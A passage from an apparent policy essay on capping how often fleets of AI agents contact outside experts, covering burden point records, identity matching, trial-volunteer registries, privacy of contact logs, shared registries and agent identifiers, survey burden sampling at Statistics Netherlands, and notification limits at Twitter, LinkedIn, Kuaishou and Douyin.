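*E* is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't, ε is the target rate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The threshold rises after a harmful error, which makes the AI's lists more inclusive, and it drifts down otherwise. Noorani and colleagues prove that after *T* problems the average rate of harm is at most

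ε + (1 + η) / (η*T*)

They make no assumptions about how people behave, which is impressive, since people may change their answers in response to the AI.

They also tried the method on 50 people, who each did 20 trials of estimating how many shapes were in a briefly shown image. In one version of the system, participants who began with the right answer abandoned it in 35.3% of trials with a harmful AI error, compared with 5.1% of trials without one.

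However, the researchers adjusted each version's threshold in a single stream across all its users. If 50 people do 20 trials each in one stream, a 5% target permits about 50 harmful errors in 1,000 trials. The average would be 5% whether each person experienced one error or two people experienced 20 each, a third experienced 10, and the other 47 experienced none.

Giving each person a separate stream would help only slowly. With η at 0.1 and 20 trials, the bound is 0.05 + 0.55, or 60%, so 12 of the 20 trials could be harmful errors under the theorem. The bound gets closer to 5% as trials accumulate, but a cap on the rate of harm doesn't cap the total. At a rate of 5%, someone who did 10,000 trials could experience about 500 harmful errors.

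The method is useful where a check before acting is impossible. The AI doesn't know the right answer during the conversation, so it can't reserve points for an error in advance. A fleet knows when it is about to phone someone, so it can check the count first. It could still use the adjustment rule for its safety margin, raising the margin after each complaint and lowering it slightly after each contact that brings none, while keeping the 10-point limit fixed. The lack of a complaint would be weak evidence, though, because many annoyed people never complain.

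### Lost records, late corrections and outages

If an agent sends an email first and records it afterwards, a crash in between leaves the expert with a burden that the record doesn't show. Reserving the points before sending avoids this. The record can still overstate the burden if an agent reserves 5 points and crashes before it calls. The software shouldn't release those points automatically after an hour, since the call might have gone through. If nobody can find out whether it did, the points should stay on the record for the usual 30 days, because a mistaken entry doesn't harm the expert, though it may keep the company from making a contact.

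Wei and Xiong treat unknown outcomes the same way, counting them as spent until somebody establishes what happened. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that records an agent's intended action before the agent takes it. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, the software marks it as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the action. Without such a rule, an agent that never received confirmation of an email might send it five times.

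A retry key also helps, but only if the email service supports it. The agent attaches the same code to every attempt to send one email, and the service ignores any attempt whose code it has already handled. Without this support, the software should treat a retry as a new contact and reserve points for it again.

Databases can also lose entries they have confirmed. In the system Guan describes, one computer accepts an entry and then copies it to others. If that computer fails before copying the entry, another takes over without it. A broken network connection can leave two computers accepting entries at the same time, and each could then approve 10 points for the same expert.

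Guan accepts these risks because losing a few counts is better than turning away all legitimate traffic. That is sensible for a website, where the requests come from customers who want an answer. For unsolicited contact, losing an entry is worse than delaying a message, because a lost entry can lead to a phone call that should never have happened, while a delayed email does the expert no harm. The company should use a database that saves each reservation on a majority of its computers before the agent acts, even though this is slower and sometimes makes the record unavailable.

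If entries go missing, the company can rebuild most of them from its email provider's logs and its phone bills. Suppose a failure on 10 June forces it to restore a copy from 3 June. Until it has filled in the missing week, its agents should make no optional contact with anyone they might have contacted during those days.

Corrections can also arrive late. Suppose an expert's count is 4 points, and an agent reports that its call, worth 5, didn't connect. The software subtracts those 5 points, and another agent then calls, which brings the count to 9. The next day, the phone company's log shows that the first call did ring. The software should record the true count of 14 rather than stop at 10, or the agents will resume too early. It should also date the missing 5 points from the day of the call, not the day of the correction.

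To make this rarer, the software should return points only on evidence from outside the agent, such as the phone company's log, because the agent that made the call benefits from getting them back. An expert who says the phone rang doesn't need to prove it.

When the record is unavailable, the software has to either allow or refuse every act. Wei and Xiong require it to refuse, which is right for optional contacts, since an outage would otherwise suspend the limit for all 50 agents at once. Notices required by law and approved urgent warnings should still go out. The company can log these separately and add them to the record later.

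Refused emails will pile up during a long outage. Networks can delay traffic that breaks a limit, drop it, or mark it and send it anyway with lower priority. Marking would be pointless here, because a marked email still reaches the expert's inbox. Delay is reasonable, as long as the agent runs the full check on each email once the record is available again. The agent should also confirm that the interview is still open, since another expert may have taken it.

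## Recognising the same person across agents and companies

The invented company counts points for each expert, but its agents write to addresses and call phone numbers, so the software has to work out which addresses and numbers reach the same person. Suppose an expert has a university address, a hospital address and a personal one. If the software treats them as three people, the agents can place 30 points on the expert in 30 days without any count going above 10.

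The opposite error is to treat several people as one. If four surgeons share a clinic's address and phone number, one complete approach to the first surgeon uses up 8 points and leaves room for only two emails to the other three. A single count is right if one assistant reads all the email and answers the phone, because the assistant has borne all 8 points. But if each surgeon has a separate phone line, a call to one shouldn't count against the others. The company should keep one count for each person, along with a list of the addresses and numbers that reach them.

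Recording one expert as three people makes the limit ineffective for that expert. Recording two experts as one person mainly loses the company some contacts, although an expert who would have liked an interview may miss out on the fee.

### Exact and probabilistic matching

Exact matching treats two records as the same person only if certain details agree completely. It works well for someone who uses one email address but can't connect an expert's three addresses. Some people also protect their privacy by using a different forwarding address for each company, and exact matching would give each address its own allowance.

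*Real-World Matching Performance of Deidentified Record-Linking Tokens* measured both errors on 20,002 pairs of patient records from Houston that reviewers had already compared by hand. One rule required the same first name, last name, gender and date of birth. A looser rule accepted a pair if any of several combinations of details matched, and some combinations allowed for different spellings.

| Rule | Same person, matched | Same person, missed | Different people, merged |
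|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 787 | 427 | 1 |
| Looser | 1,161 | 55 | 36 |

The exact rule missed about a third of the true matches, probably because of spelling differences such as "Stephen" and "Steven". A fleet of agents would probably do worse with either rule, since it rarely has a stranger's date of birth.

The invented company should match people loosely for points and refusals, because a missed match gives the same person a second allowance. It should match them strictly for permission. If an expert agrees to a phone call, a loose match could lead an agent to call someone else with a similar name.

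Probabilistic matching weighs several clues instead of requiring all of them to agree. If the clues are independent, then

odds of a match = odds before comparing × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2 × …

Each ratio is how often the clue appears when two records belong to the same person, divided by how often it appears when they don't. Suppose that one in every 1,000 pairs the company compares is a true match, and that two records have these clues:

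| Clue | Same person | Different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same full name | 90% | 0.05% | 1,800 |
| Same employer | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| Different email address | 60% | nearly 100% | 0.6 |

The odds that the two records belong to the same person are about 86 to 1, or a probability of 99%. If the employers were different, the probability would be about 18%. The company then has to decide how sure it needs to be before merging records. If it considers a missed match nine times as bad as a false one, it should merge any two records with a match probability above 10%.

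False matches also become more common as a record grows. Shiovitz, Wilcox and colleagues (2013) tested a shared database at nine clinical trial sites around Los Angeles, most of whose applicants were seeking to join depression or schizophrenia studies. It compared details such as initials, date of birth and the last four digits of the Social Security number. Among 1,132 people, it found 38 "certain" matches with someone at another site, 10 "probable" ones and 38 "possible" ones. When staff checked, all but one of the certain matches were clearly the same person, but almost all the possible ones were either different people or impossible to confirm. (Shiovitz was president of the company that owned the database.)

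A possible match was supposed to have about 1 chance in 100,000 of being a coincidence. But 1,132 people make about 640,000 pairs, so if those odds apply to each pair, we would expect about six to match by coincidence. A record of a million experts would contain about 500 billion pairs. Even at the database's standard for certainty, 1 in 10 million, there would be about 50,000 false matches.

The company can avoid some of this guesswork by letting experts identify themselves. Each email could include a link where the expert can list other addresses and phone numbers. Trial volunteers may hide their identity to earn more, but an expert who wants fewer emails has a good reason to be recognised. The company should confirm each address with a code, or a prankster could use the link to merge strangers' records. The link can't protect anyone before the first contact, and people who want to be left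 alone would have to share more personal details to use it.

### Registries of trial volunteers

Medical researchers have had to recognise the same person across competing organisations for decades. Healthy people who take part in early drug trials are usually paid, and some join a second trial too soon after the first, or at the same time. Researchers call this over-volunteering. It can expose people to dangerous combinations of drugs and make trial results unreliable.

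The UK's registry, the Over-volunteering Prevention System (TOPS), began in 2002. It stores a volunteer's National Insurance number, or passport number and country for foreigners, and the date of their last dose of a trial medicine (Boyce, Walther and colleagues, 2012, *TOPS*). The designers rejected names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans because of privacy and, for the scans, cost. A research unit that screens a volunteer can see any previous entry. The usual minimum gap between trials is three months.

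Even official numbers don't identify people perfectly. A new passport has a new number, so the Health Research Authority's *The Over-Volunteering Prevention System (TOPS)* advises units to ask for the old number too if the passport is less than a year old. Someone with two foreign passports needs two entries.

At the London unit that set up TOPS, 1% of the volunteers screened between 1997 and 2001 had finished a trial elsewhere within the previous three months. The figure rose to 4.6% in 2003, then fell to 0.5% in the first half of 2011. Boyce and colleagues think that TOPS first caught people whom the unit would have missed, then deterred others from trying. Deterrence is plausible, but TOPS can't explain most of the early rise. The figure had already reached 3.5% in 2002, when TOPS identified nobody, and TOPS found only 37 of the 83 cases in 2003. The unit found the rest in other ways,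 such as phoning other units, so it may just have been looking harder.

In Japan, the rate hasn't fallen in the same way. Fukase, Bompart and colleagues (2026), in *Over-volunteering in Phase I clinical trials*, report that a registry there detected 22,385 attempts among 866,534 people screened from 2004 to 2023, or 2.58%. The yearly rate was mostly between 2% and 3%. They suggest that Japanese volunteers know less about their registry. Institutions also don't have to use it, and some don't, mainly because of its yearly fee.

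TOPS enforces a cooldown rather than a cumulative limit, so someone who waits three months each time could join several trials every year. France's national file, VRB, is closer to a burden record. According to Bompart (2019), in *Healthy Volunteers for Clinical Trials in Resource-Poor Settings*, it holds each volunteer's identity, trial dates, any period during which they can't join another trial, and what they earned. DGS's *Foire aux questions juridiques* (2023), legal guidance from the French health ministry, gives the most a person may receive in a year, across all studies, as 6,000 euros. ARS Île-de-France's *VRB en images*, a user guide that still gives an earlier cap of 4,500 euros, requires investigators to count payments from all other studies before adding a new one.

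French law treats these payments as compensation for the constraints of taking part, so the cap also limits the burden to some extent. But the cap is mainly meant to keep money from pressuring people into trials, and it measures burden poorly, because a study that pays less uses up less of the cap for the same number of injections.

It is hard to say how well the French file works. Boyce and colleagues found no published evidence on whether it prevents over-volunteering, and Fukase and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper that gave figures for any registry, the one on TOPS.

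Abadie, Fisher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy recommendations for implementing registries to minimize over-volunteering* that volunteers learn which clinics use a voluntary registry and go to others instead. They recommend compulsory national registries, which exist in France, the UK and Malaysia. With AI agents, the operators would be the ones tempted to avoid a registry, since a company that has used up an expert's allowance gains by staying out.

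### Lists that record only a refusal

Do-not-call registries are much larger than trial registries but store less about each person. In the United States, people can add their phone numbers to a national list for free, and telemarketers have to pay for access and check it at least every 31 days. The list protects individual numbers, so it doesn't need to work out which ones belong to the same person, and someone with three numbers has to register all three.

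The US do-not-call list doesn't stop political calls, charity calls or surveys, and it mostly doesn't cover calls to businesses, so an expert's office phone would get little protection. It also doesn't record how many calls each person gets, so a telemarketer checking it couldn't tell whether someone who hasn't registered had no sales calls that week or 50.

One-click unsubscribe has a similar limitation. Bulk emails can carry a hidden instruction that lets the recipient's email program show an unsubscribe button, and Google and Yahoo have required large senders of marketing email to include it since 2024. One click usually covers one sender or mailing list, so a person with 40 unwanted senders may have to click 40 times. The button also provides no information until someone clicks it, so it can't distinguish a person who has received nine emails from one who has received none.

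If an expert unsubscribes one address, the invented fleet's suppression list should cover every address and phone number that the company has linked to that expert.

### A file on people who never agreed to it

Units have to get volunteers' permission before adding them to TOPS. The experts in the invented example haven't agreed to anything, but the company keeps a history of when its agents contacted them. The limit therefore creates a privacy risk, even though it is meant to protect people from intrusion. A rival could use the history to learn which experts a client is pursuing, and a fraudster could use it to learn who tends to answer the phone.

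The company could replace each address with a hash, a string of characters that software calculates from the address and that is always the same for the same address. But staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warn that hashed data isn't anonymous. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds. Email addresses are harder to guess, but anyone with a list of real addresses can hash them and compare the results. Fox Rothschild's *Hashing doesn't mean de-identifying* (2024) cites the case of BetterHelp, an online therapy company, where the recipient of hashed email addresses could undo the hashing.

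A keyed hash adds a secret key to the calculation, so a thief without the key can't test guesses. The software in the Houston study used a secret string and then encrypted the results with a different key for each site, which keeps a thief from linking records stolen from two sites. Anyone inside the company who can use the key can still check whether a particular person is in the record. A thief without the key can still see that the company contacted some unnamed person eight times in May, and may work out who it was from other information.

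Hashing also makes matching harder, because "Stephen" and "Steven" produce unrelated hashes. The Houston software partly solved this by adding hashes of the first initial and of a code for how the name sounds. This found more true matches but merged more records that belonged to different people.

Deleting entries quickly limits how much a thief can get, but the company has to keep them long enough to enforce its own rules. The 30-day limit requires a month of entries, the cooldown after a declined interview requires 90 days, and the yearly limit requires 365. Protecting experts from a slow build-up of contacts therefore means tracking them for longer. After 90 days, the company could reduce each entry to a date and a number of points, unless it needs more to resolve a complaint. This doesn't protect recent entries, which are probably the most useful to a thief.

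The company can also leave out the content of messages and the names of clients, but on its scale a 5-point entry is almost certainly a phone call, and a 90-day block shows that the expert declined an interview. Even if the software answers only "yes" or "no", an agent can narrow down how much contact the expert has already had by asking whether it may add 1 point, then 2, then 5. The software should therefore answer only when an agent is about to act, and log every request.

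Even with all these measures, European data-protection law still applies to the record, because it treats coded data as personal if someone can link it back to an individual. DGS also warns in its guidance on trials that "pseudonymised" and "anonymised" are not synonyms. In 2012, Boyce and colleagues described the data in TOPS as non-personal, which would be hard to defend under the current rules because they list identification numbers among the things that can identify a person. A company that contacts experts in Europe would need a legal basis for its burden record, and would have to tell the experts about it and generally show them their entries on request. It also shouldn't use the record to find out who is most likely to reply.

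The UK's data-protection regulator advises organisations to keep just enough information on a suppression list to respect a person's objection, although this seems to conflict with the right to have one's data erased. If the company deleted everything about an expert who objected, the next agent could find the same address on the web and write again. A keyed hash of the address is enough, because the software only has to test addresses that an agent is about to use. Anyone who can test an address against the list can still learn that its owner refused contact. A thief who stole an unhashed list would also get a set of working addresses. In 2004, the FTC advised against creating a national do-not-email registry, partly because spammers might use it as a source of such addresses.

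### Ten companies with 10 points each

Even if one fleet recognises every person perfectly, that doesn't limit the burden other fleets place on them. If ten companies each adopt the invented limit, they can together place 100 points on one expert in 30 days, equivalent to 20 phone calls. Lowering each company's limit to 1 point would keep the total to 10, but then no company could send even one follow-up.

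**A shared registry** would solve this most directly. Every operator would reserve points from one common count before acting, so the ten companies would share 10 points. They would have to agree on a scale and decide who holds the key for the hashes. If every company had the key, any of them could check whether a given address was in the registry. If only the registry had it, the companies would have to send it the addresses of everyone they planned to contact. A company might also learn from a refusal that a rival was already recruiting the same expert.

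A simple registry can be cheap. Setting up and running TOPS had cost £25,995 by 2012, excluding the founders' own time, or about 21 pence for each volunteer entered. A contact registry would cost much more because it would have to handle constant requests and resist attacks. Japan's experience suggests that it shouldn't charge operators a fee if joining is voluntary. Abadie and colleagues want governments to fund trial registries and make them compulsory, which would also be the best arrangement for a contact registry. A government might do this for a small group who face heavy demands, such as specialists in a rare disease, but a registry of everyone with an email address would be much more intrusive.

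**Mail and phone providers** could set limits without creating a new file, because they already handle the messages. An email provider could count all the agent messages that arrive in one inbox, whoever sent them. It would pay for this as it pays for spam filtering, and probably pass the cost on to its customers. But it couldn't count phone calls, or messages to the same person's account with another provider. It should tell the sender when it rejects a message for exceeding the limit, because an agent may take silence as a reason to follow up.

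A provider would first have to know which messages came from agents, and agent identifiers could help. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, which could link an action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) is more cautious about privacy and suggests that identifying the user may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. Kgomo wants an agent that initiates contact to carry verifiable information about whose authority it is using, what that authority permits and how to reach someone who can stop it.

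For contact limits, the identifier needs to name the operator. If it named only the agent, a fleet of 50 would look like 50 separate senders. Model details wouldn't be enough either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share a version tag and a hash of the model's weights, and unrelated companies could easily be running the same release. The paper prefers identifiers that agents' software generates cryptographically, which are unique without a central provider. But an operator could create a thousand of these, so somebody would still have to verify which company is behind each one.

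*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that services dealing only with agents could require identifiers, but that this would be harder for services that also deal with other systems. Email inboxes have this difficulty because they must also accept mail from people. If a provider limited only messages labelled as coming from agents, an operator could avoid the limit by leaving off the label. To prevent this, the provider would have to give labelled mail some advantage, such as more reliable delivery, or apply the same limit to all unsolicited mail from unfamiliar senders.

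**Limits set by the recipient** would most closely match what each person will accept. An expert could set an email program to let through two agent messages a month, or none. The recipient controls the data, and the software could be part of an ordinary email service. However, busy people may never make the effort to change the settings, so the default would matter more than the options.

| Approach | Who would run it | Who would pay | Main gap |
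|---|---|---|---|
| Shared registry | A regulator or independent charity | Taxpayers, or operators through a compulsory levy | Operators that don't take part |
| Provider limits | Mail and phone companies | Their customers | Contacts through other channels or providers |
| Agent identifiers | Operators, with an outside body to verify them | Operators | Agents that carry no identifier |
| Recipient's limits | The recipient's own software | The recipient or mail provider | People who never set a limit |

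For email, the most practical approach is for the provider to enforce a default limit that the recipient can change, and to use identifiers to group messages by operator. This requires no new file, and providers already have most of the systems they would need. However, a person who has reached the email limit could still get a full allowance of phone calls. Counting emails and calls together would require a shared registry.

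In the meantime, the invented company can act on what experts tell it. If an expert replies that nine other firms have written that month, the company's agents should stop writing to that expert, even though its own count is only 1.

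## Sharing out the burden when contacts are needed

Suppose the invented company needs to interview one heart surgeon and has 40 suitable surgeons on its list. If all of them have room for an email under the 10-point limit, the limit gives an agent no reason to choose one over another. The agent will probably write to whoever it finds first, and so will the next agent. The company therefore needs one rule for choosing whom to ask, and another for choosing between acts when several agents try to use the last few points of one expert's allowance.

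National statistics offices have a lot of experience with the first problem because they have to survey businesses without sending too many questionnaires to any one of them. Companies that send phone notifications have worked on the second, though mostly for their own benefit.

### How Statistics Netherlands chooses businesses

Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistics office, uses a method called Survey Burden Sampling, which Boonstra and Smeets (2026), in *A widely applicable sampling method for spreading the survey burden*, describe. The office first divides businesses into groups, for example by industry and size. Within each group, it then takes these steps:

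1. Give each business a random number between 0 and 1, which it keeps.
2. Sort the businesses by the burden they have already borne, lowest first. If two have borne the same burden, the one with the lower random number goes first.
3. Select the first *n* businesses, where *n* is the number the survey needs.
4. Add the survey to the burden of each selected business, then return to step 2 for the next survey.

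Suppose a group has five businesses, with random numbers of 0.62 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.88 for C, 0.34 for D and 0.47 for E. Each survey needs two businesses. The number after each letter below is that business's burden before the draw.

| Survey | Order before the draw | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B0, D0, E0, A0, C0 | B, D |
| 2 | E0, A0, C0, B1, D1 | E, A |
| 3 | C0, B1, D1, E1, A1 | C, B |
| 4 | D1, E1, A1, C1, B2 | D, E |
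| 5 | A1, C1, B2, D2, E2 | A, C |

After five surveys, every business has received two. If the office had drawn each sample independently, each business would have had about a 9% chance of getting at least four surveys and an 8% chance of getting none.

The office can also give more weight to longer questionnaires. If the third survey counted as 3, B's burden after it would be 4 and C's would be 3. The fifth survey would then go to A and D instead of A and C.

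The random numbers settle ties without favouring anyone, whereas an alphabetical list would always put businesses early in the alphabet first. Random numbers would also remove agents' bias towards people who are easy to find, at least among the experts already on the company's list.

France's statistics office, INSEE, also uses permanent random numbers to coordinate its samples. Gros and Merly-Alpa, in *The Coordination of Business Survey Samples*, report a simulation of 20 samples from about 4.4 million businesses. Coordination cut the number of businesses in three or more samples from 4,062 to 615. Their figures add up to 465,424 selections either way, so the total burden didn't change, but it was spread over 28,705 more businesses.

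Sharing out contacts protects the people who would otherwise get the most, but it disturbs others who would have heard nothing. This is usually worthwhile for a statistics office, which needs a certain number of answers. An operator that could manage with fewer contacts should reduce the number first and then share out the rest.

The invented company could use the Dutch method by ranking suitable experts by their points over the past year. If it ranked them by the 30-day count instead, an expert would return to the front of the queue a month after each approach.

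### Removing the busiest businesses by hand

Some small Dutch businesses still got many surveys, partly because the office needed to survey a large share of the businesses in some groups. After complaints, it began a pilot in May 2021 to find and spare these "hotspots". It defined a hotspot as a business that it had selected in the past 12 months for more than 3 different surveys if the business had up to 9 working persons, or more than 4 if it had 10 to 19.

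These definitions protect businesses, not individuals. A questionnaire for a three-person company probably goes to the owner or a bookkeeper. A bookkeeper who worked for ten such companies could get 30 questionnaires a year without any of the companies becoming a hotspot.

During the pilot, staff removed hotspots from samples by hand and, where possible, replaced them with other businesses. *Spreading response burden in business surveys at Statistics Netherlands* (Smeets and Klingwort, 2026) reports a test of replacement on a 2020 survey of research and development. In the part of the sample examined, 108 of 598 businesses were hotspots, and replacement reduced this to 36.

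However, replacing hotspots can bias the statistics, because the businesses that remain may differ from those that staff removed. Suppose a group contains 80 ordinary businesses that each spend €10,000 a year on research and 20 hotspots that each spend €50,000. The true average is €18,000, but a sample without hotspots would give €10,000. In a 25-year simulation of monthly samples, Smeets and Klingwort found that replacement left hotspots under-represented in 23 of 83 groups. Statisticians can correct for only some of this afterwards.

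The benefit also depended on what share of businesses the survey needed. In groups where the survey took between 4% and 41% of businesses each month, replacement cut the average number of hotspots in the monthly sample from 20 to almost none. Where it took between 41% and 48%, the average fell only from 4.9 to 4.5, and the number varied almost twice as much from month to month. The replacements had become hotspots themselves, and the office had run out of other businesses to use.

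Smeets and Klingwort also tried sampling hotspots and other businesses separately, at the same rate. This kept the sample representative and made large clusters of hotspots less likely, but it didn't lower the average number of hotspots over time.

The invented company mostly sells conversations rather than statistics, so it can usually skip the experts who get the most requests without spoiling its results. But if a client wants to know what surgeons in general think, leaving out the most requested ones could distort the answer. The company should still keep to its limit and tell the client whom it left out.

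### A queue without a burden record

Surveys should all divide businesses into the same groups so that Survey Burden Sampling can spread the load across them. Survey managers are often reluctant to change their groups, so the office mostly spreads each survey's load separately over time.

Boonstra and Smeets tested a simpler method, Rotating Random Number Sampling, that avoids this problem. It selects the businesses with the lowest random numbers in a group, then moves them to the back of the queue by giving them the group's highest numbers. In the example above, the first survey would select B and D, changing the queue from B, D, E, A, C to E, A, C, B, D. Every survey uses the same numbers, even if it groups the businesses differently.

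They simulated four surveys of about 1,000 businesses over 100 periods and repeated the simulation 120 times. They counted a business as a hotspot if it had been selected at least five times in the past 12 periods, which differs from the pilot's definition. The table gives the average percentage of businesses that were hotspots in three of the groups.

| Selections per 100 businesses each period, all surveys | Independent samples | Each survey spread separately | Rotating numbers |
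|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 11.10% | 0.48% | 0.15% |
| 32 | 28.68% | 16.91% | 3.98% |
| 88 | 85.92% | 88.06% | 88.44% |

Survey Burden Sampling did as well as rotating numbers when all four surveys shared the same groups. In the bottom row, the surveys selected each business more than ten times in 12 periods on average, so spreading the selections evenly put most businesses over the threshold of five. Independent samples produced slightly fewer hotspots, but only because they selected some businesses even more often. Only smaller samples or fewer surveys could have reduced the burden on the whole group.

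The same is true of experts. If only 300 are suitable, the invented company can't make 400 complete approaches in 30 days, even with better sorting, because each expert can be given only one in that time.

Rotating numbers don't account for the length of a questionnaire. They also spread the burden less evenly when one survey kept the same businesses for several periods in a row, because they don't track how long a business has already taken part. The invented company should therefore sort by the points in its burden record. A rotating queue might suit several companies that want to divide contacts without showing each other their records.

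### Daily limits on notifications

People who get notifications from an app have usually installed it and given permission, so they aren't third parties. But the app's operator still has to decide which of many possible messages are worth an interruption.

Twitter (now X) limited how many notifications each user could get per day and used a second rule to decide whether to send one or wait. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software regularly went through all users and skipped anyone who had reached the day's limit. For everyone else, it ranked the possible notifications and applied the second rule to the top-ranked one.

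If the software cared only about whether the user opened the current notification, it would always send one, because nobody can open a notification that they never receive. The researchers therefore trained a rule that also considered later notifications. In simplified form, it compared

value of sending = *p* × (1 + *V*opened) + (1 − *p*) × *V*ignored

value of waiting = *V*waited

where *p* is the chance that the user opens this notification. Each *V* is the number of later notifications that the user is likely to open after that outcome, with more distant ones counting for less.

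Suppose an open is worth 1, and *V* is 5.2 if the user opens this notification, 4.8 if the user ignores it and 5 if the software waits. With a 10% chance of an open, sending is worth 0.1 × (1 + 5.2) + 0.9 × 4.8 = 4.94, so the software should wait. With a 20% chance, sending is worth 5.08, so it should send.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated these effects from past data, in which users were less likely to open a notification after ignoring several in a row. They couldn't tell how much of this pattern the notifications had caused, so they tried several assumptions. In a 33-day experiment, they compared the results with Twitter's existing system, which sent a notification if the chance that the user would open it was above a fixed threshold.

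| Second rule | Daily limit | Notifications sent | Share opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | +16.8% | −12.0% |
| None | 1 higher | +22.1% | −14.4% |
| None | 2 higher | +25.0% | −15.5% |
| Learned, assuming 20% of the pattern was causal | 2 higher | −5.8% | +8.0% |

When the daily limit was the only restraint, each increase led to more notifications. With the learned rule, Twitter sent fewer notifications than before, even though the limit was higher. This suggests that an agent also needs a reason to stop before it reaches the limit.

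### Quotas and limits for a whole population

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, gives each user a daily quota of notifications and spreads it over the day. Ji, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *TIM*, predict how likely the user is to click in each time slot. If *q* is the quota and *p*ᵢ is the predicted click rate in slot *i*, the planned number for that slot is

*n*ᵢ = *q* × *p*ᵢ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ)

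A separate algorithm sets the quota, and the plan has to add up to exactly that number. A user with a quota of six and click rates of 1%, 2% and 3% in three slots gets one, two and three notifications in those slots. Another user with the same quota but click rates a tenth as high also gets six.

The plan raised the click rate by 1.2% compared with spreading notifications evenly, and did not significantly change how many people switched notifications off. It is a sensible way to time messages that somebody has already decided to send, but a poor model for a burden limit, because it treats the quota as an amount to deliver rather than a maximum.

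Writing "at most" instead of "exactly" helps less than one might hope. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, consider a limit of this kind on the total number of notifications that LinkedIn, the professional network, sends to all its users. For each possible notification, they estimate how much it would raise the chance that the user visits soon:

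gain = chance of a visit if LinkedIn sends it − chance of a visit if it doesn't

The best plan is then to send every notification whose gain, plus a weighted chance of a click, exceeds a single threshold for all users. If the limit is high enough to allow every useful notification, the threshold falls to zero, and LinkedIn sends anything that benefits it even slightly.

The total limit also doesn't protect any one person. Suppose it allows 100 notifications across 50 users, and ten of them respond so readily that even their tenth notification is worth more to LinkedIn than anyone else's first. Those ten would get all 100. The estimated gain grows with the time since the last notification, which encourages spacing but doesn't limit how many notifications one person can get.

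An operator can enforce both kinds of limit in one plan. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) gives a general formula for choosing the most valuable set of messages within a cap for each user, a cap for each channel and a shared budget. The formula also allows a minimum number of messages for each campaign, but an operator should not set one when writing to strangers. If the invented company had promised a client 1,000 emails, its software would have to find 1,000 places to send them, even if many were poor matches.

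### Learning when people have had enough

Newer systems are designed to learn how much each user will tolerate. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one at LinkedIn that can send a notification to the phone's screen, update only the number on the app's icon, or do nothing. Its training penalizes sending too many notifications. Compared with LinkedIn's previous system, it increased visits by 0.72% while sending 1.68% fewer notifications.

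Other agents also benefit from having a less burdensome option. Before an agent in the invented fleet makes a 5-point call, it should check whether a 2-point follow-up would be enough.

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has gone further and dropped fixed daily budgets. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, in which software agents decide whether to send a notification and when to consider the user again. Training rewards the agents for user activity and penalizes them when people turn notifications off. The only fixed limits are minutes-long pauses after a notification or after the person uses the app.

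In a 14-day experiment, 1.9% fewer users turned notifications off than under the previous system, which had planned each user's notifications in advance. A new way of estimating long-term value also cut the share of users who got more than 30 notifications a day by 9.3%, but some people still got more than 30. A system that learns from average reactions can make extreme cases rarer, but it can't guarantee a maximum for each person.

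### Why clicks are a poor guide to burden

All these systems learn mainly from what the sender wants, such as opened notifications and visits to the app. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that users may open a notification and get nothing from it. *HGenPush* (2026), which describes another notification system, accepts that clicks can't fully capture satisfaction, and also uses what people watch after they click. But a video platform wants people to watch more anyway, so this measure doesn't separate the user's interests from the sender's.

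A company whose app annoys its users risks losing them, so its interests overlap with theirs to some extent. Twitter's experiment gives this some support, since the learned rule led to fewer notifications and a higher share of opens. But the overlap depends on users being able to leave. An expert who never signed up has no account to close, and a company that annoys one expert can move on to the next.

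Third parties also can't give the signal Douyin uses, because they never granted a permission they could withdraw. Even among users, this signal is weak. When Twitter sent 25% more notifications for 33 days, the share of users who allowed them didn't change significantly, because people rarely change that setting. If Twitter couldn't detect annoyance this way, a company that writes to a few hundred experts is unlikely to detect it from complaints.

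Replies can also be misleading. If an expert writes back to demand that the emails stop, software that counts replies could record that as a success.

The invented company can still use predictions, but only to reduce contact. If an expert has ignored two emails, a low predicted chance of a reply is a good reason to stop before the limit. The company should never raise the limit because the predicted chance is high. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a perfect second rule would make a separate limit unnecessary, but such a rule would have to account fully for the expert's interests, and nobody can train one on replies alone.

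### Keeping a reserve

Legally required notices and approved urgent warnings can take an expert over the invented fleet's limit of 10 points. The company could make this rarer by reserving 2 of those points for these notices and warnings. An ordinary contact could then go ahead only if it left the expert at 8 points or fewer.

In the earlier example, an expert had 8 points when a second agent sent an email on day 14. Two required notices then raised the total to 11. With a reserve, the second agent would have had to wait, and the notices would have brought the total to exactly 10. The second agent could have sent its email on day 35, after the first agent's email and follow-up had dropped out of the window.

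A reserve of 2 points still leaves room for one complete approach of 8 points. The company should use its records to set the size of the reserve, for example by making it large enough to cover the notices that 95% of experts get in any 30 days. It shouldn't release unused reserve points at the end of the month for ordinary contacts, because an urgent message could arrive the next day.

### Choosing between acts

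If points are first come, first served, the fastest agent gets them, whatever its message is worth. LinkedIn's system avoids this for messages that can wait. Yuan and colleagues describe how it sends time-sensitive notifications immediately but queues others, such as birthday reminders, and reconsiders them every four hours. The invented company could hold ordinary proposals until the end of each day and then compare them.

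Suppose an expert has room for 2 more points of ordinary contact, and three agents each propose an action on the same day. The dollar values are invented too.

| Proposed act | Points | Worth to the company and client | Worth to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up to an unanswered offer | 2 | $70 | $5 |
| New offer in the expert's special field | 1 | $40 | $30 |
| Corrected address for an interview the expert has accepted | 1 | $20 | $50 |

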